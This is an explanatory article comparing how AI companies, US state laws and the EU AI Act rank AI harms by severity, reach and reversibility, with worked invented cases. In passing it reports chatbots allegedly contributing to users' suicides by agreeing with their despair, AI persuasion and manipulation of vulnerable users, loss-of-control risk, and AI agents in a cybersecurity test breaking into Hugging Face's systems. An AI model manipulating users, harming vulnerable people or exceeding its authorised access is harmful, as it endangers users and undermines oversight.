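# Reach and reversibility in ranking AI harms

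## What it means to rank AI harms

Ranking AI harms means deciding which of the injuries, losses and abuses that AI systems cause, or might cause, to deal with first. Companies that build large AI models, legislators and technical standards bodies all do this. They consider much the same factors: how likely a harm is, how many people it affects, how far it spreads and whether it can be undone. But the leading AI companies, the European Union and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) each have their own rules for combining these factors.

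Nobody can deal with every AI harm at once, because testing a model before release takes skilled staff and computing time, and a regulator has only so many inspectors. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of the agency's guidance on managing AI risk, warns that trying to eliminate risk entirely can backfire, because unrealistic expectations lead organisations to waste scarce resources. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report from an international organisation based in Beijing, says that public attention is also scarce.

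There are many possible AI harms to rank. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier review that gathered 1,725 documented AI risks from 74 frameworks and fitted most of them into 24 types. The World Internet Conference cites a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, which logged about 2,700 AI incidents and hazards from media reports in 2024, about 4,600 in 2025 and more than 4,600 in the first eight months of 2026. Those figures track news coverage, so they don't measure how fast harm is growing, and they leave out harms that no journalist hears about.

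### The terms

Severity is how bad a harm is for a person who suffers it, regardless of how many people do. A chatbot that recommends a dull film does its user a very minor harm, while one that recommends a fatal dose of a medicine does one of the most severe. Severity also depends on how long a harm lasts, since six months without income is worse than a week.

Many writers use "severity" more loosely. Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts to rate AI risks on a five-step severity scale whose top step includes any harm that kills more than a million people, so the scale already takes into account how many people are harmed. In business and human rights, the United Nations human rights office likewise defines "severe" by the gravity of an impact, the number of people affected and the limits on restoring them.

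A harm spreads if it passes from the people first affected to others without a further failure of the AI system. Before Ireland's 2025 presidential election, a deepfake (realistic AI-made footage) circulated on social media with the false claim that the candidate Catherine Connolly had withdrawn. People could then share the video without more help from the AI tool that made it. But if a chatbot gives a thousand users the same wrong tax advice, it has failed a thousand times, and the harm has not spread in this sense.

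A harm is reversible if someone can restore the victim to the situation they were in before it. If a bank's fraud filter wrongly freezes a customer's account, and the bank unfreezes it the next morning and refunds the late fees, the harm was reversible. Under the United Nations guide, a harm is reversible only if the victim can be restored to a situation at least equivalent to the one before, and money counts only to the extent that it can achieve this. By that test, a payment to a bereaved family does not make a death reversible.

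Withdrawal means stopping or removing the cause of a harm, which is separate from undoing the harm. The platform that carried the Irish video took it down after people reported it, but the people who had watched it may not all have learned that it was false. The World Internet Conference describes a clearer example, an experiment with nearly 1,000 high school students. Some of them practised mathematics with an AI tutor that could give them the answers, and their practice results improved. After the researchers took the tutor away, those students scored about 17% lower in examinations than students who had never had it.

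Probability is the chance that an event happens in a stated period or on a stated occasion. Suppose a translation app has a 2% chance of garbling a hotel booking on any given trip, at a cost of $100, and a 0.1% chance of garbling a visa form, at a cost of $3,000. Expected harm is the probability of an event multiplied by the harm it would do, summed over all the events that might happen:

$$\text{expected harm} = \sum_i p_i \times h_i$$

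Here *p* is the probability of each event and *h* is the harm it would do. For the traveller, the total is $2 for the hotel plus $3 for the visa, or $5 a trip. The visa mistake contributes more, although it is rarer.

Rankings usually start with expected harm. NIST defines risk as a composite of an event's probability and the size of its consequences. The international risk-management standard ISO 31000, as Saeri and colleagues summarise it, advises organisations to rank risks by impact weighted by likelihood and then allocate effort in proportion to expected harm.

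Risk analysts have long kept more information than that single product. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) observed that people cannot avoid risk and can only choose between risks. They defined risk as a set of triplets, each giving what could happen, how likely it is and what would follow. Paté-Cornell (2025) describes the result of a quantitative analysis as a probability distribution, which gives the chance of each possible outcome. Two risks can have the same expected harm but very different distributions, and much of the disagreement about ranking starts with such cases.

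### Three meanings of reach

Reach is the number of people a harm affects. This can mean the number exposed to possible harm because they use a system or see its output, the total number hurt over a year or over the life of a product, or the number hurt in one event.

For a chatbot, these numbers are very far apart. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, counted more than 1 billion active users in July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). By November, OpenAI product lead Adam Fry put the figure for ChatGPT at 1.2 billion, according to Schwartz's *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume* (2026). The true number of people may be lower because one person can have several accounts or devices, a problem that OpenAI's own research acknowledges, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*. Even if the true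 number is much lower, a very large number of people are exposed.

The total number of people hurt is far smaller, and nobody has a firm figure. A father's suit over the suicide of his 15-year-old son is one of 33 coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). No court has yet tested the allegations in these suits. The number of suits could overstate or understate the number of people hurt, since some claims may fail and most people who come to harm never sue.

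A single event usually hurts one person. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* describes a lawsuit in which a mother alleges that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. If the allegation is right, this was a private failure, meaning harmful AI behaviour in an exchange that only one user, or very few people, can see. The same product could then have a reach of a billion, some unknown smaller number, or one, depending on which count a rule uses.

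Written rules often leave the meaning of reach open, or settle it with a word or two. The United Nations guide counts the people who are or will be affected, which is close to people hurt in total. The UN Guiding Principles Reporting Framework's *Severe Human Rights Impact*, a definition for companies that report on the same principles, counts the people who are or could be affected, which is closer to people exposed. The World Internet Conference judges the potential consequences of a risk by its reach, duration and reversibility, without defining reach. But it reserves one of its response categories, rapid response, for urgent harms where the effects of an individual incident are fairly local. That treats reach as the number of people hurt in one event, so a chatbot failure that recurs every day would still count as local.

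### Four invented cases

The four cases below are invented and describe no real attack, product or agency. They use round numbers to make the arithmetic easy.

- Case A: each year there is a 1% chance that an AI-enabled attack kills 1,000 people at once.
- Case B: a chatbot has 800 million users, and each year it contributes to the death of one user in 10 million. The deaths happen separately.
- Case C: 50 million people see a false AI-made post, and a correction follows within a day.
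- Case D: an automated system wrongly refuses benefits to 20,000 people. The agency reverses the refusals after six months.

| Case | People exposed | People hurt in total | People hurt in one event | Can the victims get back to where they were? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Not specified | None in most years, 1,000 in a year with an attack | 1,000 | No |
| B | 800 million | 80 a year | 1 | No |
| C | 50 million | Unknown; it depends on what people did before the correction | Unknown, for the same reason | Mostly, if the correction reaches them |
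| D | Everyone the system assesses | 20,000 | 1 per refusal, or 20,000 if the faulty system counts as one event | Partly |

Only case C clearly involves spread, since viewers can forward the post themselves. In case D, reversing a refusal withdraws the bad decision and back payment restores the money, but a claimant who lost a flat in the third month is still without it.

Cases A and B both involve deaths, so we can compare them directly by expected harm. The expected toll for A is 0.01 × 1,000, or 10 deaths a year. For B it is 800 million divided by 10 million, or 80 deaths a year. On this measure B is eight times worse, and the yearly chance of the attack would have to rise from 1% to 8% for the two to be equal.

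Even so, many people would put A first. One reason is catastrophe aversion, or giving many deaths in one event more weight than the same number of deaths in separate events. This attitude has long featured in arguments over nuclear power. Probe International's *Probability Times Consequence* (1986) criticizes what its author was taught as a student, that the public's idea of risk was irrational. The technical definition of risk gives probability and consequence equal weight, but the public worried much more about the size of a possible meltdown than they were reassured by its low probability. That is good evidence of how people feel about disasters, but whether they are right to feel that way is a separate question.

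Some of the reasons don't depend on giving catastrophes special weight. A thousand deaths in one day could overwhelm a city's hospitals or start a war. A count of expected deaths from the attack leaves out these effects, but a fuller estimate of the harm in case A would include them.

The 1% is also much less certain than the 80. A company could in principle find and count separate deaths, but the chance of an attack that has never happened is a judgement. If the true chance were 10%, A would cause 100 expected deaths a year, more than B. If it were 0.1%, A would cause one. But uncertainty alone does not reverse the order. Someone who thought 10% and 0.1% equally likely would use an average of about 5%, or 50 expected deaths, which is still fewer than 80.

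The chatbot in case B "contributes" to the 80 deaths, so some of those people might have died without it. A careful analyst would count only the part of each death that the chatbot caused. B would rank below A only if that part were less than one eighth.

People also tend to judge a risk more leniently when the victims chose to take it, and the users in case B chose to open the chatbot. That choice matters less when the user is a child or in crisis. In October 2026, Tech Justice Law, a legal organisation acting for the plaintiffs, filed three suits against OpenAI, one of which concerns the death of a 15-year-old.

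The timing of the deaths matters as well. The chance of no attack in case A over a decade is 0.99 to the tenth power, or about 90%, so most decades would pass with no deaths from A and about 800 from B. Over a century, the chance of at least one attack is about 63%. An official who judged only by past events would usually overlook A, and one who judged by the worst single day would see little harm in B. The severity of the harm is the same in both cases, and anyone who counts every death equally and accepts the invented numbers has to put B first.

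Expected deaths don't help rank cases C and D, which as described kill nobody. Comparing them with A and B requires an exchange rate between kinds of harm, which Saeri and colleagues set with their five-step scale. Its "substantial" step covers 1 to 99 casualties or financial losses of $1 million to $100 million. If each claimant in case D went without $3,000, the loss would be $60 million, which puts case D on the same step as one year of case B. Over the five-year period that the experts considered, though, case B causes 400 deaths and moves up to "severe". The researchers caution that the steps for different kinds of harm may not be equivalent.

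The order depends on the measure. Case B ranks first by expected deaths and, among the cases with a figure for it, by people exposed. Case A ranks first by deaths in one event. Case D ranks first by people hurt, unless being misled for a day counts as a hurt. If it does, case C has far more people hurt than case D.

Two questions follow. How do the rules that companies, legislators and standards bodies already use order cases like these? And is that order justified?

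## Company safety frameworks: a minimum size of harm

Large AI companies publish frameworks that list the dangers they test their models for and the precautions they will take if a model proves dangerous. Each framework sets a threshold, a minimum size of harm below which it does not apply, but the frameworks don't usually rank harms by severity. OpenAI has put numbers on its threshold, which makes the rule fairly easy to understand.

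### OpenAI's five criteria

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) covers new risks of severe harm from the most advanced AI models. The company tracks three of them. A model might help people make biological or chemical weapons, help them carry out cyberattacks, or speed up AI research so much that humans struggle to keep control of the results.

For each of these, OpenAI works out how the harm could happen and sets two levels of ability, High and Critical. In biology, for example, a model is High if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. Staff run automated tests on each new frontier model before release. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, reviews the results and can call for deeper tests by human experts. OpenAI must have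 adequate safeguards in place before it releases a High model, and a Critical model needs them during development too. The committee makes recommendations and the company's leadership decides.

A risk gets all this attention only if it meets five criteria:

- Plausible: someone can identify a chain of causes that leads from the AI ability to a severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or borrow tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
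- Severe: the harm could plausibly reach a minimum size.
- Net new: nobody could bring about the same outcome with the tools of about 2021, at the same scale, at the same cost or with the same kind of attacker.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: once the outcome happens, people feel the severe harm immediately, or it is bound to follow because no feasible remedy exists.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets its minimum size of harm in a footnote, which defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. This threshold combines severity with reach, but the footnote doesn't specify whether the thousands must be hurt in one event or can add up over years and many separate conversations. The risks the framework tracks suggest large events, and its entry for Critical biological capability mentions millions of deaths.

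Probability plays almost no part at this stage. For a harm to be plausible, there must be a believable way it could happen, but OpenAI sets no minimum probability. The company considers likelihood later, when it judges whether its safeguards have made a severe harm unlikely enough for release.

The last criterion is looser than a test of reversibility. A cyberattack that shut down a country's banks for a month could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage at once, and it would count as instantaneous even if the banks later recovered every account. Slow harms have to be irremediable instead, which here seems to mean that nobody could stop the damage once it was under way. That is closer to asking whether withdrawal would work than whether the victims could fully recover. The criterion therefore excludes slow harms that somebody could correct along the way.

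### What it means to require every criterion

Written as logic, the rule is:

$$\text{tracked} = \text{plausible} \land \text{measurable} \land \text{severe} \land \text{net new} \land (\text{instantaneous} \lor \text{irremediable})$$

The symbol ∧ means "and", and ∨ means "or". Unlike a calculation of expected harm, this rule doesn't allow an extreme result on one criterion to make up for missing another.

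A single suicide to which a chatbot contributed fully meets the last criterion, because the death is immediate and irreversible. The route from the conversation to the death is at least plausible, since dozens of lawsuits allege one. But the threshold is thousands of deaths, and a harm below it doesn't qualify even if it is permanent.

Suppose one AI failure is certain to kill 900 people a year, and another has a 1% chance each year of killing 5,000. The expected harm is 900 deaths a year for the first and 50 for the second. A framework that sets its minimum between 900 and 5,000 deaths in a single year or event would track only the second risk.

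A risk can also go untracked for reasons other than its severity. OpenAI believes that nuclear risks are likely to be substantially more severe than radiological ones, but it tracks neither. Much of the relevant knowledge is classified, and the company says it cannot fully study the development of nuclear weapons outside a classified setting. It has put nuclear and radiological risks on a second list, Research Categories, where it promises to keep developing its understanding of the threat and ways to measure it. That list is also only for abilities that could contribute to severe harm as the footnote defines it, so a risk that is too small doesn't qualify for either list.

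### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, had a category for persuasion. According to the definition quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a model would be rated Critical, the top level, if it could produce content that would convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest. Version 2 removed the category and did not make persuasion a Research Category.

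OpenAI gave two reasons for the change. It thinks many problems around AI persuasion need solutions from society as a whole, such as laws on labelling AI-made content. It also stated that persuasion risks do not fit the framework's criteria, pointing to its definition of severe harm. OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), lists the measures it relies on instead: its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave; restrictions on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying; and investigations of misuse. The framework adds that OpenAI continues to study the "persuasive and relational capabilities" of its models, including their effect on users' emotional well-being.

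A chatbot that gradually draws a lonely user into dependence on it is persuading one person in private, while a fake news campaign during an election is trying to persuade a country. OpenAI moved both out of its framework with the same short explanation, which includes no estimate of how many people either might hurt.

Mowshowitz thinks the "instantaneous or irremediable" criterion is the only technical explanation for the decision to exclude persuasion. He agrees that there is good reason to leave out harms people can deal with after they start, but thinks persuasion may not be one of them. Someone whom a model has thoroughly persuaded will not want to reverse the change, and a sufficiently persuasive model could also convince people that it was not dangerous. OpenAI's sentence refers to the footnote on size, so the size threshold may have been enough to exclude persuasion without the other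 criterion. Either way, his argument applies most strongly to models far more persuasive than those of 2025.

Other critics objected on behalf of people whom today's models might harm. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), a *Fortune* report, quotes Courtney Radsch, a technology policy specialist at Brookings and other research organisations. She argued that persuasion might be "existentially dangerous to individuals such as children" or people who know little about AI. Oren Etzioni, the former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called the downgrade a mistake, given how persuasive language models were becoming.

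An AI safety researcher outside OpenAI defended the change. Speaking anonymously because his employer had not authorised him to comment, he told Goldman and Kahn that it was reasonable to handle malicious persuasion through terms of service. He argued that persuasion is hard to test before release and more ambiguous than help with a chemical attack. The argument has some merit, because the same skill can do good. Goldman and Kahn mention research at Cornell and MIT in which conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories. A test that measured only how persuasive a model was would have counted that as a danger.

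The researcher's argument about measurement doesn't address Radsch's concern about who gets hurt. Even with a perfect test, a model that severely harmed a few hundred vulnerable children would still fall below a threshold of thousands of deaths or grave injuries.

### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before OpenAI's first framework. The original version covered catastrophic risks, giving thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples. It counted only harms that an AI model directly caused and that would not have happened without it. It had no separate condition about whether victims could recover. Anthropic has revised the policy many times since. OpenAI's figures are almost the same, and OpenAI acknowledges that its reports on a model's abilities and safeguards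 parallel Anthropic's.

OpenAI based its criteria partly on Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025. Meta's four criteria were "plausible", "catastrophic", "net new", and "instantaneous or irremediable". Meta defined a catastrophic outcome as one with large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible effects, so reversibility appears in two of the four. OpenAI added "measurable" and replaced Meta's description of a catastrophe with numbers, which makes the rule clearer and leaves less room for judgement. Meta applied its criteria to cyberattacks and to chemical and biological weapons.

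Mowshowitz complained in May 2025 that none of the similar frameworks at other companies included persuasion. That September, Google DeepMind added a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation to the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework. A model reaches this level if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations over the course of their interactions with it, likely causing additional harm at severe scale.

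This level still sets a minimum size of harm, but it gives no number of deaths or dollars. It also concerns what happens in conversations with the model, which are usually private. Harm could reach a severe scale through a very large number of separate conversations, and the definition does not require the victims to suffer at the same time. So of these companies' levels, Google DeepMind's could most easily cover private failures. How many it would cover depends on what the company accepts as "severe scale" and which situations it treats as high-stakes. A chatbot that agreed with a suicidal user's despair might do great harm without much skill at manipulation, and this level would miss it.

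### The single-incident rule

Governments have borrowed the idea of a threshold but set it lower. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for dealing with catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. It adds the condition that the harm must arise from a single incident.

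The California definition uses a single-incident rule, which counts only the deaths or losses from one event. An attack that kills 51 people meets the definition, but 5,000 deaths in 5,000 separate conversations do not.

The California law also limits how the incident can happen. The model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaped the control of its developer or user, or acted without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. A chatbot that encourages self-harm while working as its developer deployed it doesn't obviously fit any of these. So the law's definition would probably not cover a faulty update that led to 60 suicides, even if a court treated it as one incident.

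SB 53 takes some account of single victims in its reporting rules. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, including a loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury, even to one person. An ordinary harmful conversation still does not have to be reported, because the developer has not lost control of the model.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act had a different definition at first. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 covered "critical harm", meaning at least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm did not have to come from a single incident, but it had to come through a weapon of mass destruction or through an AI system acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025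 after agreeing to amendments that brought it close to California's law. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It is the company's official framework under California's SB 53 and a public summary of how it follows the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Its definition of systemic risk includes the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of property damage or losses, from a single incident. SB 53 counts serious injuries together with deaths, but OpenAI's definition mentions deaths and not serious injuries, so an incident that killed 10 people and seriously injured 60 would meet the law's threshold but not OpenAI's. This may matter little in practice, because OpenAI presents the number as one example of a severe harm and the law applies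 whatever the company writes.

OpenAI now has two thresholds, and the one in the Preparedness Framework is much higher than the one in the new document. If "thousands" means at least 2,000 people, the framework requires about 40 times as many victims. If "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, it requires 200 times as much damage. OpenAI explains that the older framework describes the company's own approach to the most serious risks and so may use different definitions. When it announced the new document, OpenAI described the Preparedness Framework as still "the foundation" of how it manages those risks.

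Manipulation returned in the new document as one of four categories of systemic risk, alongside cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI calls its work on manipulation exploratory. It does not yet estimate the probability and severity of harm from manipulation, as it does for the other three categories, and it sets no levels for how manipulative a model may become. Its examples are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to sway public opinion, and none involves a chatbot and one vulnerable user. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release addresses many of these dangers better than testing beforehand.

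### The case for a high threshold

OpenAI says it sets a high bar so that the most severe risks receive "attention commensurate with their magnitude". It adds that the framework is only one part of its safety work, and that the rest deals with many smaller harms.

The case for a minimum size of harm is stronger than that short explanation suggests. A company that tests for every harm may not test for any of them properly, particularly if staff spend most of their time on problems that are already causing complaints. Frequent harms also produce evidence. If a chatbot gives bad medical advice every day, users complain, journalists write about it and engineers can measure whether the next version does better. Engineers can't learn to prevent an engineered pandemic this way. OpenAI says in another footnote that experience with past products is an important source of information about existing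 risks, but that a new kind of severe harm may need strong safeguards before it has ever happened.

This is a good argument for having a separate process for rare disasters. It justifies leaving smaller harms out of that process only if another process handles them adequately, and showing that OpenAI's other safeguards do so would take separate evidence. The argument also depends on the smaller harms being visible. People complain about bad medical advice, but someone whom a chatbot talked out of seeking help may never realise anything went wrong.

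The threshold also fits poorly with the phrase "commensurate with their magnitude". If attention were proportional to magnitude, a harm half as large would get about half as much. Under a threshold, a harm just above the line gets full attention and one just below it gets none within this framework. OpenAI could defend the line as a practical shortcut, since no company can calculate the size of every risk precisely. But it would still need to justify where it draws the line, and it does not explain why it uses thousands of people here and 50 elsewhere.

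A more general criticism is that the framework covers very few kinds of harm. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) compares the three tracked risks with the MIT AI Risk Repository, which sorts AI risks into 24 categories, and concludes that OpenAI gives low priority to testing for 21 of them. The paper names lethal autonomous weapons and high-yield explosives as examples of missing risks that could be very large.

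The count of 21 is less damaging than it sounds, because the categories are not equally important. Three categories could in principle contain most of the expected harm from AI, and it would be reasonable for a company to concentrate on them. The comparison does show that the framework is not a general guide to which AI harms matter. The paper also argues that even for the three tracked risks, OpenAI requests tests without truly requiring them. OpenAI does state that every covered model goes through automated tests before release, but it also decides which models are covered.

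Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, told Goldman and Kahn it would be troubling if companies lowered the priority of particular risks just as their systems began to approach them. Persuasion might be such a case. But one removal doesn't establish a trend, and OpenAI added the five criteria and the Research Categories in the same revision.

### OpenAI's plan to revise the framework

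OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) announced that the company needed a broader approach than its current Preparedness Framework. Two events had prompted this. AI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and early evidence suggested that Astra, an unreleased OpenAI model, might be Critical in cybersecurity. The company had paused one kind of training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer.

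In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) called this a rewrite. OpenAI said it would "evolve" the framework and gave no date. It plans to combine monitoring, security and alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend) and apply them throughout training as well as at release. The announcement does not mention changing the minimum size of harm or bringing persuasion back.

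No new version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework seems to have appeared by early December 2026, so the April 2025 criteria still apply. At the start of September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) used the existing definition of Critical and concluded that Astra met it. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* mentioned work on a framework for documenting that a training run is safe. OpenAI may intend this as part of the revised Preparedness Framework or as a separate document.

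Under a threshold, a small incident involving a tracked risk can still matter as a warning of a large one. The break-in at Hugging Face caused nowhere near hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, but it stopped work across OpenAI because it was evidence about an ability that could do far more. A death after a private conversation is much worse than a break-in at one company, but it is not a warning of any harm on the tracked list, so the framework gives OpenAI no reason to respond in the same way.

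### Cases A to D under these rules

The table shows how the four invented cases do against the two size thresholds. It takes "thousands" to mean at least 2,000 people.

| Case | Preparedness Framework: thousands of victims or hundreds of billions of dollars | California: more than 50 victims or $1 billion in one incident |
|---|---|---|
| A: 1% yearly chance of an attack that kills 1,000 | Probably meets it, once grave injuries are counted | Meets it |
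| B: 80 separate deaths a year | Fails, unless deaths and grave injuries add up over time | Fails, with one death per incident |
| C: 50 million people see a false post for a day | Fails, on the harm described | Fails, on the harm described |
| D: 20,000 people lose benefits for six months | Fails, at about $60 million | Fails, at about $60 million |

Case A probably meets OpenAI's size threshold, but only because the framework counts grave injuries as well as deaths. A thousand deaths are not "thousands", though an attack that kills 1,000 people would probably gravely injure at least as many. The attack must also meet the framework's other four criteria, which an AI-assisted biological attack probably would. Its 1% probability makes no difference to OpenAI's threshold or the California law's. Whether the California law covers the attack depends more on its details than its size. The law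 covers an attack in which the AI gave expert help with a biological weapon, but it might not cover a cyberattack that a human gang directed using AI as a tool.

Case B has eight times the expected deaths of case A and fails both tests. It would fail the California rule however many users died, because each death is a separate incident. Under OpenAI's rule, the result depends on whether deaths add up over time without limit, which the footnote leaves open. If they do, the chatbot would reach 2,000 deaths after 25 years. If it also contributed to 24 grave injuries for each death, deaths and injuries together would reach 2,000 in a single year. A company that read its footnote this way would have to look for those injuries, then decide whether the harm was net new and whether the company could measure it before release. Google DeepMind's manipulation level might cover some of the 80 deaths,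 if the chatbot had changed what those users believed or did.

Nobody is known to have died or lost money in case C, so the minimum size of harm alone excludes it. But if the false post belonged to a coordinated campaign, it would fall under manipulation in OpenAI's newer framework, which the company addresses mostly by monitoring after release. Google DeepMind's level fits case C less well, because the 50 million people saw a post and never interacted with the model that made it.

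Case D is far below both thresholds. At $3,000 per claimant, an agency would have to refuse about 333,000 people to cause $1 billion in losses, and about 67 million to cause $200 billion. Losing a flat would not normally count as a grave injury. The system might not be a frontier model either, in which case none of these rules would apply to it, however large the harm.

Under each of these thresholds, only case A clearly qualifies. The rules do not rank B, C and D, so a company that followed them exactly would still need another way to decide whether 80 deaths a year should come before 20,000 wrongly refused claims.

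## The EU AI Act: listed uses, user numbers and serious incidents

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sorts AI systems mainly by their purpose, and the number of people exposed to a system barely affects this sorting. The Act therefore puts heavy duties on a system that decides who receives public benefits and light ones on a general chatbot. Reach and reversibility matter more in the Act's criteria for changing the list of high-risk uses, its rules for the most capable AI models and its rules on reporting serious incidents.

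The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, according to AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024), a plain-text copy of the law. It does not require anyone to calculate expected harm by multiplying the two for each system. Legislators instead judged whole categories of use in advance.

### Tiers set by use

The European Commission's overview *AI Act* describes four levels of risk. The Act bans practices at the top level, such as social scoring and predicting from a profile that someone will commit a crime. High-risk systems are legal, but their makers must meet requirements in areas such as data quality, documentation and human oversight. At the third level, companies must give people certain information. For example, a chatbot's maker must ensure that users know they are talking to a machine, unless that is obvious. Most AI falls into the lowest level, where the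 Act adds no duties.

Fines follow roughly the same order. A company can be fined up to 7% of its worldwide annual turnover for a banned practice and up to 3% for most other breaches. Authorities consider the number of people affected and the damage they suffered only when setting the amount.

An AI system can be high-risk under the Act if it is a regulated product, such as a lift or a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside safety assessment. Any other system can be high-risk only if its use is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democracy. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describes the list as exhaustive and a system's intended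 purpose as the only relevant test. Software that ranks job applicants is therefore high-risk even at a firm that hires three people a year, and a chatbot does not become high-risk by having hundreds of millions of users.

Under Article 6 of the Act, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 6 AI Act Classification rules for high-risk AI systems*, a system for a listed use is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The exemption never applies to systems that profile people. Article 6 has no provision that makes an unlisted use high-risk because it turns out to be dangerous.

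General-purpose chatbots may still be classified as high-risk. According to the European Commission's draft, if a provider presents a system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, those uses count as part of its intended purpose. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes them. If the final version keeps this reading, a chatbot could become high-risk because people might use it to screen job applicants, while its most dangerous conversations, those with users in despair, would not affect the classification.

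Two of the bans apply more directly to those conversations. They prohibit systems from distorting someone's behaviour in a way reasonably likely to cause significant harm, either through manipulative or deceptive techniques or by exploiting a weakness due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Harm to one person can be enough. When the Commission judges whether harm is significant, it considers factors including the harm's severity, scale, duration and reversibility, any cumulative effects and how vulnerable the victims are, according to *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox. Wide reach can help to make a harm significant, but a grave and permanent injury to one user is significant without it.

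The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that the bans do not require intent to deceive. Wiggin, also a law firm, reports that the Commission's examples of exploiting vulnerability include chatbots that supposedly provide mental health support. A general chatbot that keeps agreeing with a suicidal 15-year-old is a harder case. The ban on exploiting vulnerability covers him because of his age, but the company could argue that its chatbot was too agreeable and did not exploit him.

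In July 2026, legislators added two bans to the Act, which the Commission counts as one practice. They cover AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which added the bans, justifies the one on intimate images partly by the potential for lasting psychological harm and "abuse at scale", but that ban sets no minimum number of victims. It applies to systems built to make such images, and to general systems if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get the images out of them and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. Legislators could write a similar rule for chatbots that encourage self-harm or give instructions for it, but so far the Act has none.

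### Adding a use to the list

The Commission can add uses to Annex III without a full new law, although the European Parliament and the member governments have three months to object. Under Article 7, a new use must fall within one of the eight existing areas, and its risk must be at least equal to the risk from systems already listed.

To judge that risk, the Commission has to take into account the criteria in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 7*, a page that reproduces the provision:

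- the system's intended purpose, and how widely people use it or are likely to
- the data it uses, especially sensitive personal data
- how far it acts on its own, and whether a human can override it
- any harm it has already caused, or serious concerns shown by reports or documented allegations
- how intense the harm could be, and whether it could affect many people or fall heavily on one group
- how dependent people are on the outcome, especially if they cannot reasonably opt out
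- whether people are in a weak position in relation to whoever is using the system, for example because of age, knowledge or poverty
- whether the outcome is easy to correct or reverse
- the likely benefits of the system
- whether existing EU law already offers effective redress or prevention.

Reach appears twice in this list, as the number of people exposed and the number who could be hurt. Neither has a minimum, and the Act gives no weights for the criteria, so the Commission could treat intense harm to a small group as equal to milder harm to many. That makes Article 7 more flexible than a threshold of 50 deaths, but decisions under it are harder to predict.

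Under the Act, an outcome with an adverse impact on health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible. A company therefore cannot argue that a wrongful refusal of benefits is harmless because an appeal can overturn it. But a use can join the list only if it threatens health, safety or fundamental rights, so nearly every relevant harm is classed as not easily reversible. The criterion cannot distinguish a six-month loss of benefits from a death, and the Commission would have to do that through the intensity of the harm.

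Suppose the Commission wanted to add companion chatbots, which people use for friendship and emotional support, to the Act's list of high-risk uses. Several criteria would favour this, since many people use the chatbots, some users are children, the worst harm is death, and families have made documented allegations in court. Other criteria would count against it, because users can close the app and some benefit from it. The Commission might well conclude that the risk was high enough to list them.

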